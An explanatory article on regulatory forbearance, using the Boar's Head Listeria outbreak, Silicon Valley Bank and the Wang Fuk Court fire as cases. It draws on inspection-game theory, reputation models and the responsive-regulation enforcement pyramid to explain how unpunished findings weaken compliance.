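# Regulatory forbearance and the loss of monitoring credibility before major disasters

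## How inspections, findings and sanctions fit together

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to sanction a problem that it knows about and has the power to sanction. Examples include a bank supervisor leaving an insolvent bank open and a food agency letting a plant with a long list of violations keep running. Forbearance matters to the study of disasters because several struck firms whose regulators had already recorded serious problems.

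The Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, is a recent case. In 2024 its liverwurst, sold in shops across the United States, was contaminated with *Listeria*, a bacterium that can grow at refrigerator temperatures. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that oversees meat plants, reported in its *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) that the outbreak sickened 61 people in 19 states and killed ten of them. Inspectors had warned of a possible imminent threat to food safety at the plant nearly two years earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boar's Head plant posed an 'imminent threat' years before listeria outbreak* (2024). They logged 69 violations there in the year to August 2024, according to ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules*.

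Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Investigators have asked related questions about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. At the meat plant and the bank, at least, it is unclear why the overseers' inspections and written findings did so little good.

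### The monitoring chain

Monitoring relies on a chain of steps, which a restaurant kitchen can illustrate. A rule requires the owner to keep chilled food below a set temperature, and an inspector visits to check the fridge with a thermometer. If the fridge is too warm, the inspector records a finding, which is a conclusion by an inspector, supervisor or auditor that a firm has broken a rule or runs an unacceptable risk. The next step is a demand for correction, such as an order to repair the fridge by Friday. If the fridge is still warm when the inspector returns on Friday, the city imposes a sanction by fining the owner or shutting the kitchen. A sanction is a penalty that a legal authority imposes on a firm because of a finding. The last step is a change in conduct, in which the owner starts reading the thermometer every morning without an inspector present.

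People easily run the demand for correction and the sanction together, but they affect the owner very differently. A demand for correction makes the owner pay for a repair that the rule required all along. An owner who expects nothing worse can afford to wait: if no inspector comes, the repair costs nothing, and if one does come, it costs roughly what it would have cost anyway. A sanction makes waiting more expensive than complying. (So do lawsuits, lost customers and a bad conscience, which is part of the reason many firms obey rules that nobody enforces.)

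Each step of this process was in place at Jarratt. Federal rules require makers of ready-to-eat meat to control *Listeria* and allow several methods. The Jarratt plant relied on sanitation alone, with no later treatment to kill the bacterium and no additive to slow its growth. Inspectors from Virginia's agriculture department inspected the plant on FSIS's behalf. Their findings included meat residue from the previous day's production, condensation dripping onto exposed product, and cracked floors that could hold water. After each finding, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions.

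FSIS did not suspend inspection on the liverwurst line until 25 July 2024, although the outbreak had been running since May. It extended the suspension to the whole plant four days later. A suspension amounts to a shutdown, because a US meat plant cannot lawfully operate without inspection. Federal reports listed no enforcement action against the company for January to March 2024, the latest quarter for which figures were public when the violations came to light, according to ABC News. Boar's Head maintained that it had dealt with every issue immediately. That may be true, but a plant can promptly correct 69 violations without making any lasting change to how it cleans.

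### Forbearance and four other failures

The term "forbearance" came into use in US bank supervision in the 1980s, when regulators let some troubled banks run temporarily with less capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) than the rules required. Kaufman (1987) criticised the practice at the time in *Bank Capital Forbearance And Public Policy*. *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a handbook chapter on the methods of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, defines forbearance more broadly as refraining from enforcement. In that sense, any regulator can practise it.

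Forbearance is a break between the finding and the sanction, in which a regulator knows of a problem and has the power to punish it but does not. If the regulator does not know of the problem or lacks the power to punish it, the failure is a different one and needs a different remedy.

| Category | What went wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate rule | No rule covered the hazard, so the regulator had nothing to enforce | A better rule |
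| No check | A rule existed, but nobody looked | More inspections, or better-aimed ones |
| Missed problem | An inspector looked and did not see it | More skill, time or better instruments |
| Concealment | The firm hid or falsified the evidence | Surprise visits, protection for informants, penalties for lying |
| Forbearance | The regulator had both the finding and the power, and imposed no sanction | Use of the power it already had |

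Most disasters involve more than one of these categories, so it is easier to classify each problem than each disaster. The fire at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate under renovation, killed 168 people in November 2025, after residents had complained about safety for more than a year. A judge-led committee found that no government department had taken effective ownership of the fire hazards, as The Straits Times reported in *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026). The testimony mostly suggests problems other than forbearance, though the committee's finding could look like forbearance on a large scale.

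Two professors told the inquiry into the Wang Fuk Court fire that local building regulations deal largely with fires that start indoors, whereas this one started outside, which is a gap in the rules (Wong, 2026, *Wang Fuk Court fire result of 'systemic failure' in policy*). Wong and Cheng reported that the Fire Services Department visited the estate 26 times after the renovation began but never assessed its fire risk, so the visits were no check on that risk. Labour Department officers following up complaints about workers smoking made 16 inspections and recorded that they had found no smokers or cigarette stubs (China Daily, 2026). The committee later concluded that a cigarette was the likely cause of the fire. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026), reported that an official admitted her department had accepted old certificates as proof that newly installed scaffolding netting was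 safe, because nobody cross-checked them. The departments missed both the smoking and the netting problem, though a firm that hands in old certificates for new netting may also be concealing something.

How much the contractors concealed is in dispute. *Deceitful firms mostly to blame for deadly Tai Po blaze* (Wong, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer blamed the fire mainly on their deceit and deliberate omissions. The government had an obvious interest in that explanation. According to RTHK (2026), the committee's own counsel said the evidence appeared to show that officials gave contractors advance notice of inspections, which let them cover their tracks. The final report held the contractor and the project consultant primarily responsible and four government departments partly responsible.

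Very little of this is forbearance. The Labour Department was willing to punish violations at this site. It issued six improvement notices and launched three prosecutions, all over unsafe work at height, according to The Standard's *LD states previous review found Wang Fuk Court scaffolding net complied*. It also sent written reminders about fire safety, the last after a visit six days before the blaze, but its officers had no finding about smoking to act on. The official who testified about the netting's old certificates conceded that in October 2024 she had wrongly told a complainant that the law did not cover fire resistance. An official who mistakenly believes she has no power to act is not choosing to hold back.

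Silicon Valley Bank is a better example. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, concluded in its review of the failure that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, which is a missed problem. It also concluded that supervisors did not do enough to make the bank quickly fix the weaknesses they had identified, which is forbearance. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that examiners had found various issues over several examinations, yet the bank kept its supervisory ratings until August 2022, about seven months before it failed (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

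Whether FSIS's conduct at Jarratt counts as forbearance depends on what exactly the agency knew. It had the violations on file, and the July 2024 suspension showed that it had the power to act. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Rosa DeLauro criticised the Department of Agriculture because officials had documented repeated problems and taken no stronger action. FSIS, however, concluded that inspectors need better training and tools to recognise when many separate violations add up to a systemic failure. By that account, inspectors missed the pattern even though every piece of it was in the files. The inspection documents also recorded dirt and damp but contained no test result confirming *Listeria* in the plant.

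Forbearance still seems the right word for the response to the individual violations, given that inspectors had identified the danger so long before. The word implies a choice, however, and officials may never have actually decided against punishing Boar's Head. To people inside the plant, though, a decision not to punish looks the same as a failure to consider punishment.

### Delegation, capture and leniency

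Delegated oversight, which is often discussed alongside forbearance, is an arrangement in which employees of the regulated firm carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing's did for the US aviation regulator before the 737 MAX crashes. Who does the checking doesn't determine how strict the checks are or whether the regulator acts on the findings. The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt had a milder arrangement, in which the inspectors worked for the state of Virginia rather than the company, and they recorded dozens of violations.

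Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is only one possible motive for forbearance. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the regulator of savings and loan associations (thrifts) left troubled ones open during the crisis of the 1980s either because it thought they could recover or because it wanted to delay drawing on the insurance fund that would have to absorb their losses. Neither reason requires a wish to please the industry. Capture also does not always lead to forbearance, because a captured regulator can get the same result earlier by writing weak rules or not inspecting.

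Leniency toward firms that cooperate is harder to distinguish from forbearance because it meets the same definition: the regulator knows of a violation and has the power to act, but holds back. The difference is that this leniency is conditional, so the threat of a penalty remains. A regulator may announce that a firm that reports and repairs its own violation will pay a reduced fine or none, and that a firm that breaks the bargain will pay in full. If firms find that they can break the bargain without being penalized, the policy has become forbearance.

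### The claim and its main rival

The claim to test is that unpunished findings lower later compliance. Enforcement credibility is the degree to which firms expect a sanction if they leave a finding uncorrected, and it falls when they see that nothing follows a finding. Managers then have less reason to spend money on corrections before the next visit, so the same problems recur and inspectors record them again. Inspections may continue at the same rate but have less and less effect on how the firm behaves.

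The Jarratt record is consistent with this claim but does not prove it. Donald Schaffner, a Rutgers University food scientist who had reviewed the documents, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the same problems recurring weeks apart indicated a plant struggling to keep up with sanitation. The record would look much the same if managers had instead learned that they could neglect sanitation without being punished. Plants with equally bad records but no outbreak rarely make the news, so a collection of disasters cannot show how often unpunished findings lead to one. A proper test would check whether compliance worsened after findings went unpunished, and would compare those firms with similar firms that were penalized.

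Forbearance can also do harm without changing what anyone expects of the regulator. Kaufman argued that insured depositors have little reason to watch their bank, so the owners of a bank with hardly any capital left are likely to gamble, since they keep any gains while the FDIC pays for the losses. Such an owner would be tempted to gamble even if certain that the regulator would be strict next year. A bad outcome after forbearance therefore does not by itself show that enforcement lost its credibility.

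The main opposing view is that leniency often works and encourages firms to keep sharing information with inspectors. Most inspectors see only a small part of what a firm does and depend on its staff for much of the rest, such as maintenance logs, test results and accounts of near misses. If every admission leads to a fine, staff will admit less. When a firm is willing to comply but lacks the money or skill, a fine may also use up money it would have spent on repairs.

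*Other Resolution Alternatives* gives some figures on whether leniency works in bank supervision. During the farm slump of the 1980s, the FDIC temporarily exempted 301 banks with heavy farm or energy lending from its capital requirements. Most were insolvent or close to it, and 236 survived. A separate programme gave 29 savings banks a form of paper capital to help them through a rise in interest rates. Twenty-two needed no further help, and the other seven cost the FDIC about $480 million.

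That is a respectable record, but it doesn't include what closing the same banks early would have cost. The FDIC also selected banks whose troubles came from the wider economy rather than bad management, and the farm slump turned out to be temporary. The same chapter attributes the thrift insurer's much wider use of forbearance to a lack of money, and reports that the insurer ended up insolvent. Bank survival also doesn't show whether leniency kept information flowing.

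The two views are partly compatible, because both allow leniency backed by a credible threat. The handbook chapter recommends monitoring a bank closely and ending the relief once the bank deteriorates past a point fixed in advance, so the bank knows roughly what will bring the sanction. At Jarratt, FSIS stopped the liverwurst line the day Maryland's health department confirmed *Listeria* in an unopened package from a shop.

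## How firms learn whether a regulator will punish

A firm that leaves a finding uncorrected saves the cost of correcting it but risks a sanction. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their standard way of analysing such a choice. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by using the same time and money lawfully. Becker wrote mainly about crime but meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, white-collar offences and traffic violations too, and it applies to firms almost unchanged.

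### The expected penalty

Let g be the amount a firm saves by violating a rule, F the size of the sanction, and p the chance that the sanction follows. A firm that cares only about its average result complies when g is less than the expected penalty, p × F. If a violation saves $2 million and the sanction is $10 million, the firm complies when it thinks the chance of a sanction is above 20%.

Becker's own formula uses utility (how much a person values an outcome) instead of money, to account for attitudes to risk. For someone indifferent to risk, a 10% rise in the chance of punishment deters as much as a 10% rise in its size. People who enjoy risk respond more to the chance, and people who dislike it respond more to the size. Becker observed that judges commonly think the chance matters more, which in his model would mean that offenders generally like risk. A company that could not survive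 losing its licence may well dislike it.

A firm's chance of being punished for a violation is the chance that an inspector finds it multiplied by the chance that the regulator then punishes it. Suppose inspectors find half of all violations and the agency punishes 40% of those, so the firm's chance of punishment is 20%. If the agency starts punishing only 10% of the violations found, that chance drops to 5%. When punishment is this rare, more inspection is a poor substitute for it, because even finding every violation would raise the chance only to 10%.

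For simplicity, we assume from here on that the inspector has already found the problem and ordered a repair. Then p is the chance that the firm is sanctioned if it doesn't make the repair, and the firm's estimate of p measures the regulator's enforcement credibility.

### The inspection game

Becker treated p as something that society chooses by spending more or less on police and courts. A real regulator decides case by case and has costs of its own. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which a firm chooses whether to comply and a regulator chooses whether to enforce. Von Stengel (2014) notes in *Recursive Inspection Games* that such games have been applied to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

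In the restaurant example, the inspector has told the owner to repair the warm fridge by Friday. Going back on Friday, ready to impose a fine, costs the city c whether or not the owner has done the repair. If the owner hasn't, enforcement prevents harm worth b to the city. With g = 2, F = 10, c = 1 and b = 4, the results for the two sides are as follows.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
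| **Regulator enforces** | Regulator −1, firm 0 | Regulator −1, firm −8 |
| **Regulator holds back** | Regulator 0, firm 0 | Regulator −4, firm +2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the firm always complied, the regulator would save money by staying at home. The firm would then do better to violate, which would bring the regulator back, and so on round the table. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is one in which both sides are unpredictable and neither can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. (Penalty kicks in football work the same way, since a kicker who always shot left would soon face a goalkeeper who always dived left.)

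The firm gets 0 from complying and 2 − 10p from violating. These payoffs are equal when p is g/F, or 20%, so the regulator enforces with that probability. The regulator loses 1 if it enforces and 4 times the probability of a violation if it holds back. These losses are equal when the firm violates with probability c/b, or 25%. The 25% can also describe an industry in which one firm in four leaves its findings uncorrected.

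If the fine doubles to 20, the firm becomes indifferent at a 10% chance of a sanction, so the regulator needs to enforce only half as often. Violations stay at 25%, because c and b have not changed. Tsebelis (1989) pointed out this odd result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often offences occur. He thought that many analysts missed this because they treated a thinking opponent like the weather, which does not respond to what people do. Police can respond, and may send out more patrols if they know that drivers are speeding.

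Reducing violations in this game requires changing the regulator's own costs and benefits. If enforcement cost 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate would fall to 12.5%. If it cost 5, more than the harm at stake, the regulator would never enforce and the firm would always violate, whatever fine the law set.

### Objections to Tsebelis's result

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, found that the result holds only under rather narrow conditions. It fails if the policy-maker moves first and the other side responds. If both sides move at once, it holds only if the choice is between a few distinct options and the payoffs change only slightly. Few firms face such a choice. The restaurant owner, for example, can keep the food a degree or two above the limit, and can repair the fridge cheaply or well. A large change in the payoffs can also make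 the result fail. If the fine in the example fell from 10 to 1, below the 2 that the owner saves, the owner would violate even if the inspector came back every time.

Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, let offenders choose how far to break the rule and let the two sides move in turn. In their model, a heavier sanction always reduces non-compliance, whichever side goes first. Tsebelis (1993), however, defended his original conclusion in *Penalty and Crime*, reaching it again in one model where each side is unsure about the other and in another with more than two options.

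Tsebelis's result requires the police to cut back their work when penalties rise. In *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, Tullock (1995) made the more practical objection that police supervisors would not let them. This is a fair point about patrols, but it probably has less force for a regulator deciding whether to press a case over a damp floor, because few outsiders would notice the decision.

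In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the game on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Some could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft, while others could pay 5 points to inspect and earn 10 for each thief they caught. Everyone played 15 rounds with a penalty of 6 points and 15 with a penalty of 25, with the order reversed in half the sessions. In theory, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

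People stole less than half the time under the heavy penalty, compared with more than half under the light one. Inspectors also cut back under the heavy penalty, though by less than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters because people do not reason as far ahead as the theory requires. A company with lawyers and a compliance department might come closer to the theory than players in a laboratory, but it would probably not match it exactly.

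A weaker version of Tsebelis's point still applies to forbearance. A legislature that raises the maximum fine without addressing the regulator's reasons for not imposing fines may reduce violations less than it hopes, and could even increase them. If firms fight a fine of 20 much harder in court, so that enforcement costs the regulator 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium violation rate in the example rises from 25% to 50%.

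### The commitment problem

The regulator does much better if it can bind itself in advance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, studied an inspector that can announce how often it will inspect. The inspected party has promised to comply, so it can hardly announce that it will break its word. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) concluded in their survey, *Inspection Games*, that this kind of leadership suits inspection problems naturally.

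In the fridge example, commitment cuts the regulator's average loss from 1 to about 0.2. Suppose the regulator publicly commits to following up 20% of its orders, the same share as before, chosen by a lottery that anyone can check. The firm then gains nothing by violating, and at 21% it would be worse off violating than complying. It therefore complies, and the regulator's only remaining loss comes from carrying out the follow-ups.

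One condition is that the regulator must prefer compliance to punishing many violations, as von Stengel makes explicit. Suppose an agency gained 4 for every violation it punished and lost nothing from those it missed. At a 20% enforcement rate, it would average 0.6 from firms that always violated and −0.2 from firms that always complied, so it would have no reason to deter violations.

The regulator also needs the means to carry out its plan, because its commitment works only while an inspection remains. Von Stengel analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits and a firm that can count them. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one visit, the firm plans one violation, and the penalty equals the gain. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with a probability of one third. If the inspector does visit then, the firm sees that no visits remain and violates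 in the second period. Otherwise, the firm knows that the visit is still to come and complies.

Leshem and Tabbach argue that committing to a level of enforcement in advance is sometimes a mistake. They consider cases in which catching an offender also repairs some of the harm, such as when a polluter can be made to clean up an oil spill. An agency that promises to investigate every spill equally hard will waste effort on small ones. If sanctions are low, the promise won't deter much, and the agency does better to wait and match its effort to the damage. Their argument applies to uniform promises, though. A regulator that could tie its response to the severity of each violation would avoid much of the waste.

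Once the firm complies, each follow-up the regulator announced costs it 1 and prevents nothing, so the regulator could save money by quietly cancelling them. Firms that foresee this won't believe the announcement. Economists call this the commitment problem, in which a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would cost whoever made it.

The problem is worst when the harm has already happened. Suppose an inspector discovers that a plant dumped waste throughout last year but has since stopped producing it. The agency would have to spend time and legal fees to impose a sanction, which could not undo the dumping. Judged on its own, the case is not worth bringing. But an agency that judged every case that way would never punish past violations, and if firms knew this, they would all violate. In the numerical example, the agency would then lose 4 each time, compared with 0.2 under a binding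 commitment.

### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

In the basic inspection game, firms learn nothing about the regulator from unpunished violations, because both sides already know each other's costs. A regulator that enforces 20% of the time will let three violations in a row go unpunished about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 51%), and a firm would attribute such a run to luck and carry on as before. Unpunished findings can weaken enforcement credibility only if the firm is unsure how willing the regulator is to punish. Regulator reputation, meaning what firms infer about that willingness from the regulator's past acts, matters only because of this uncertainty.

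Economists developed the theory using the example of shops. In a puzzle devised by the German economist Reinhard Selten, a chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt the chain more than sharing the market would, so its only reason to fight would be to deter later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the 19th town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. A perfectly rational chain therefore never fights, which is hard to reconcile with how businesses behave.

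Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the puzzle by adding a small amount of doubt about the players' payoffs. As long as rivals think the chain might be one of the few that profit from a price war, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because fighting keeps rivals unsure. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly concluded that a fight that loses money on its own can pay for itself by deterring other rivals. In their account, rivals' uncertainty about the chain makes it reasonable for them to judge its future conduct by its past.

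The chain-store game can also describe regulation, with the regulator as the chain and firms with uncorrected findings as its rivals. Suppose sanctioning a firm costs the regulator 6 units and prevents 4 units of harm, for a net loss of 2. If the sanction also persuades ten other firms to each correct a violation of the same size, it prevents another 40 units of harm. A regulator that would prefer not to punish any firm may therefore have good reason to punish the first few severely.

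The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that put regulators at a disadvantage. The owners of a chain keep the profits from a reputation for toughness, while the head of an agency may leave within a few years and pass the benefit to a successor. An agency head near the end of a term therefore has less reason to punish, much like the chain in Selten's last town. Also, a tough chain in these models always fights, so a single failure to fight shows that it is not tough. A strict regulator lets some findings pass for good reasons, such as weak evidence or a trivial breach. Firms therefore cannot conclude much from one unpunished finding and have to revise their opinion gradually.

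### An illustrative example of belief updating

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the shift works. A firm believes that its regulator is either strict, sanctioning 60% of findings, or lenient, sanctioning 10%. At first it thinks the two are equally likely, so it puts the probability of a sanction at 35%, halfway between the two rates. As before, the firm saves 2 by violating and the sanction is 10, so complying is the better choice as long as that probability is above 20%. Even a firm that means to comply will miss some deadlines and see how the regulator responds.

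If 100 regulators, 50 strict and 50 lenient, each had one finding to act on, 20 of the strict ones and 45 of the lenient ones would impose no sanction. Strict regulators make up 20 of those 65, or 31%. A firm that sees a finding go unsanctioned therefore puts the chance that its regulator is strict at 31%, and its expected chance of a sanction drops to 25%. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

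| What the firm has seen | Probability that the regulator is strict | Expected chance of a sanction | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% | Yes |
| One unpunished finding | 31% | 25% | Yes |
| Two unpunished findings | 16% | 18% | No |
| Three unpunished findings | 8% | 14% | No |
| Three unpunished findings, then a sanction | 35% | 27% | Yes |

After the first unpunished finding, the firm thinks the regulator is less likely to punish it, but it continues to comply. After the second, it starts violating, even though the regulator has responded the same way both times. Someone tracking only compliance would see no problem until the violations began.

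One sanction restores much of a firm's expectation that it will be punished. A strict regulator is six times as likely as a lenient one to impose a sanction, but a lenient regulator is only a little over twice as likely to leave a finding unpunished, so a single sanction outweighs roughly two unpunished findings. If the regulator then lets the very next finding pass, however, the firm's expected chance of punishment falls to 19.5% and violating is worthwhile again. After six unpunished findings in a row, one sanction would raise that chance only to about 12%, and the regulator would need a second to raise it above 20%.

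The expected chance of punishment cannot fall below 10%, because even the lenient regulator punishes one time in ten. If the sanction were 25 instead of 10, the firm would comply at any chance above 8%, however much forbearance it had seen. A very large penalty can therefore keep the firm compliant even if the regulator has a reputation for leniency, provided that the lenient regulator would still impose it one time in ten, which is a strong assumption for such a large penalty.

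### How far real firms fit the example

The example assumes that the firm knows what each type of regulator does and always draws the correct conclusion. Rauhut and Junker compared their participants' choices with computer simulations and concluded that people make errors both in learning from what others do and in acting on what they have learned. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one long-lived inspector facing a population of would-be offenders who consider only the short run and reason imperfectly, so the inspector has to plan its enforcement over time. A regulator's record can thus influence conduct even if nobody calculates a probability, though the thresholds in the table would no longer hold.

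Firms may also misread a lack of punishment. If a finding has brought no sanction after six months, the regulator could have dropped the matter, or its lawyers could still be preparing the case. Some regulators deliberately warn first and punish later. In the economist Winston Harrington's model of targeted enforcement, a regulator treats first offenders leniently and reserves its fines for firms with a bad record. Under this policy, firms learn nothing about the regulator's strictness from an unpunished first finding, because strict and lenient regulators would both let it go, but they would learn a great deal from an unpunished fifth. The same number of unpunished findings can therefore damage a regulator's credibility by very different amounts, depending on what it has told firms to expect.

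A firm's misreading can also help the regulator. The firm may take a stern letter for the start of a prosecution that the official who wrote it never planned. Such letters presumably become less effective once a firm has received several without a summons.

Many firms comply for reasons that have little to do with sanctions. Becker's formula for the number of offences includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he expected offending to fall as people became more law-abiding. The example can include managers' reluctance to break a rule as d, measured in the same units as g. The firm then complies when g is smaller than p × F + d. If d is 1, the firm complies whenever the chance of a sanction is above 10%, so it would still comply after the three unpunished findings in the table. If d is more than 2, it complies even if its managers are certain that nobody will punish them. Forbearance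 changes the conduct of firms in between, whose managers mildly prefer to obey the law but could be swayed by the cost of complying.

A firm that already knows its regulator well has little left to learn. Suppose a bank has dealt with the same supervisor for 20 years and is 95% sure that the supervisor is strict. After two unpunished findings, the bank would still expect a sanction about half the time, and its estimate would fall below 20% only after six. If the bank were completely sure, no number of unpunished findings would change its view. Worse compliance at such a firm probably has another cause, such as a rise in the cost of complying or news that the regulator has changed. A budget cut or a new agency head can suddenly make 20 years of experience out of date, and the firm may then consider the regulator about equally likely to be strict or lenient.

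The example also takes the regulator's conduct as fixed, which fits poorly with the theory of reputation. If lenient regulators sometimes punish for show, a shrewd firm will give less weight to the sanctions it sees. Suppose lenient regulators began sanctioning 40% of findings to look strict. A sanction would then be only one and a half times as likely to come from a strict regulator, and would hardly improve the regulator's reputation. But firms would also have less reason to care which type they faced, because even a lenient regulator would punish often enough to make compliance worthwhile.

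Firms also learn from how a regulator treats others, but they usually see a biased sample. Agencies tend to announce their fines, and newspapers report them. Far fewer people hear about findings that go unpunished, and in bank supervision the findings are normally confidential. A firm that has never been in trouble may therefore think the regulator is stricter than it is, while firms with many unpunished findings know it is more lenient. Researchers have measured how much fining one firm improves compliance at others, but news about forbearance is harder to trace because it spreads through trade associations, shared consultants and employees who change jobs. If that news spreads, a regulator can lose credibility even with firms it has never inspected. Otherwise, the loss will be concentrated among the firms with the worst records, which are also the most likely to cause a disaster.

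## Escalating penalties and the need for a credible last resort

Regulators that warn before they punish can draw on responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should start with persuasion and get tougher only with firms that fail to correct themselves. The best-known version, from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), is arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement, according to *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*. The US aviation regulator's 2015 compliance policy and the graduated powers in the EU's AI Act also put milder measures first.

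### Tit-for-tat enforcement

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) explained why a firm with no sense of civic duty might cooperate with a regulator. He started with two Californian pollution cases. In one, a firm and its local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, at a lower cost. In the other, the two sides fought for years, and the firm eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz added two hypothetical cases in which one side takes advantage of the other, and gave rough annual figures for all four.

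| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million, emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million, emissions fall by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million, emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million, emissions fall by 75 tons |

In any single year, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If both do so, they end up in the bottom right corner, where each does worse than in the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

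The agency can escape the dilemma by playing tit for tat, being flexible with firms that complied last year and strict with those that evaded. A firm that always complies then pays $2 million a year, while one that always evades pays $1 million in the first year and $3 million in every later year. Scholz estimated that a typical company values a dollar next year at about 80 cents today. At that rate, the present value of the costs is $10 million for permanent compliance and $13 million for permanent evasion. Evasion is cheaper only for a firm that values next year's dollar at less than 50 cents, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy.

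Tit for tat also depends on the agency finding out fairly soon what the firm did. The 80 cents shrinks to 64 if discovery takes two years and to 41 if it takes four, at which point the firm gains by evading. Scholz thought this helped explain why the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), with 1,515 sites per inspector, was less cooperative than the Food and Drug Administration's food processing division, with 77.

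### The steps of the enforcement pyramid

Scholz's agency has only two settings. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid, a ladder of responses that starts with persuasion and rises to severe sanctions if a firm does not correct itself. Applied to the restaurant with the warm fridge, their example would run as follows:

1. The inspector explains the danger and persuades the owner to repair the fridge.
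2. If the fridge stays warm, the city sends a warning letter.
3. If the letter fails, the city imposes a civil fine, which needs no criminal conviction.
4. If the owner still does nothing, prosecutors bring a criminal case.
5. The city then suspends the restaurant's licence.
6. As a last resort, it revokes the licence for good.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom. The steps differ between industries, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought this set might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking.

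A firm faces harsher treatment if it fails to correct a problem and milder treatment if it corrects it. If the treatment stayed harsh after a firm reformed, the firm would have little reason to reform. But a plant that promptly corrects each problem and then repeats it could receive the mildest treatment for years, which is roughly what happened at Boar's Head's Jarratt plant. Ayres and Braithwaite adopt the political theorist Robert Goodin's advice to forgive but never forget, so an inspector starts afresh with a firm each year but still remembers how it behaved before.

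The case for starting with persuasion draws on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He found that the same manager could want both to make money and to obey the law. An inspector who opens with threats insults managers who meant to comply, and court cases take time away from inspections. But an agency that never punishes invites managers to put money first. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if they believed the threat to punish the 5%. His figures were an impression, not a measurement, but they illustrate the idea that severe sanctions can influence firms that never face them.

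Sanctions can also help people inside a firm who want to comply. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take an inspector aside and say that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would pay if the inspector insisted. This works only if head office worries about what the inspector might do next. Such conversations also partly address the concern that penalties stop staff from sharing information. Staff may well tell more to a friendly inspector from a powerful agency than to a hostile inspector or a powerless one.

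More controversially, Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that a regulator can settle more of its cases by persuasion when the harshest sanction it can use is more severe. They started from a classification of 96 Australian regulators, which included a group they called benign big guns. These agencies had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. Braithwaite acknowledged in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data could not measure how well these agencies achieved their goals. A powerful agency that rarely punishes could be persuading firms very effectively, or it could be timid.

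### Unusable top sanctions and missing middle steps

A regulator's severest penalty helps it persuade firms to comply only if they think it might use that penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would accept this only for the most extraordinary offences, so the agency can do little about ordinary ones. Similarly, juries may refuse to convict if they think the sentence is too harsh.

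Such a threat can be very weak, as the expected penalty from the previous section shows. Suppose losing the licence would cost the restaurant owner 100, but the city would revoke it in only one of every 200 cases of an unrepaired fridge. The expected penalty is 0.5, less than the 2 the owner saves by not repairing the fridge. A fine of 6 that the city imposes half the time has an expected penalty of 3, so it deters the owner more than a threat over 16 times as large.

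Many agencies lack intermediate penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of increasing seriousness and a law with only two sanctions, suited to the third and fourth. The regulator cannot punish the two mildest offences without seeming unfair, and it can punish the fifth only lightly, so a bold firm may profit from breaking the rules more seriously. An agency that can only send letters or close the site has a similar problem. It will probably keep sending letters, and when it finally seeks closure, a judge or minister may reasonably ask why it never tried anything in between.

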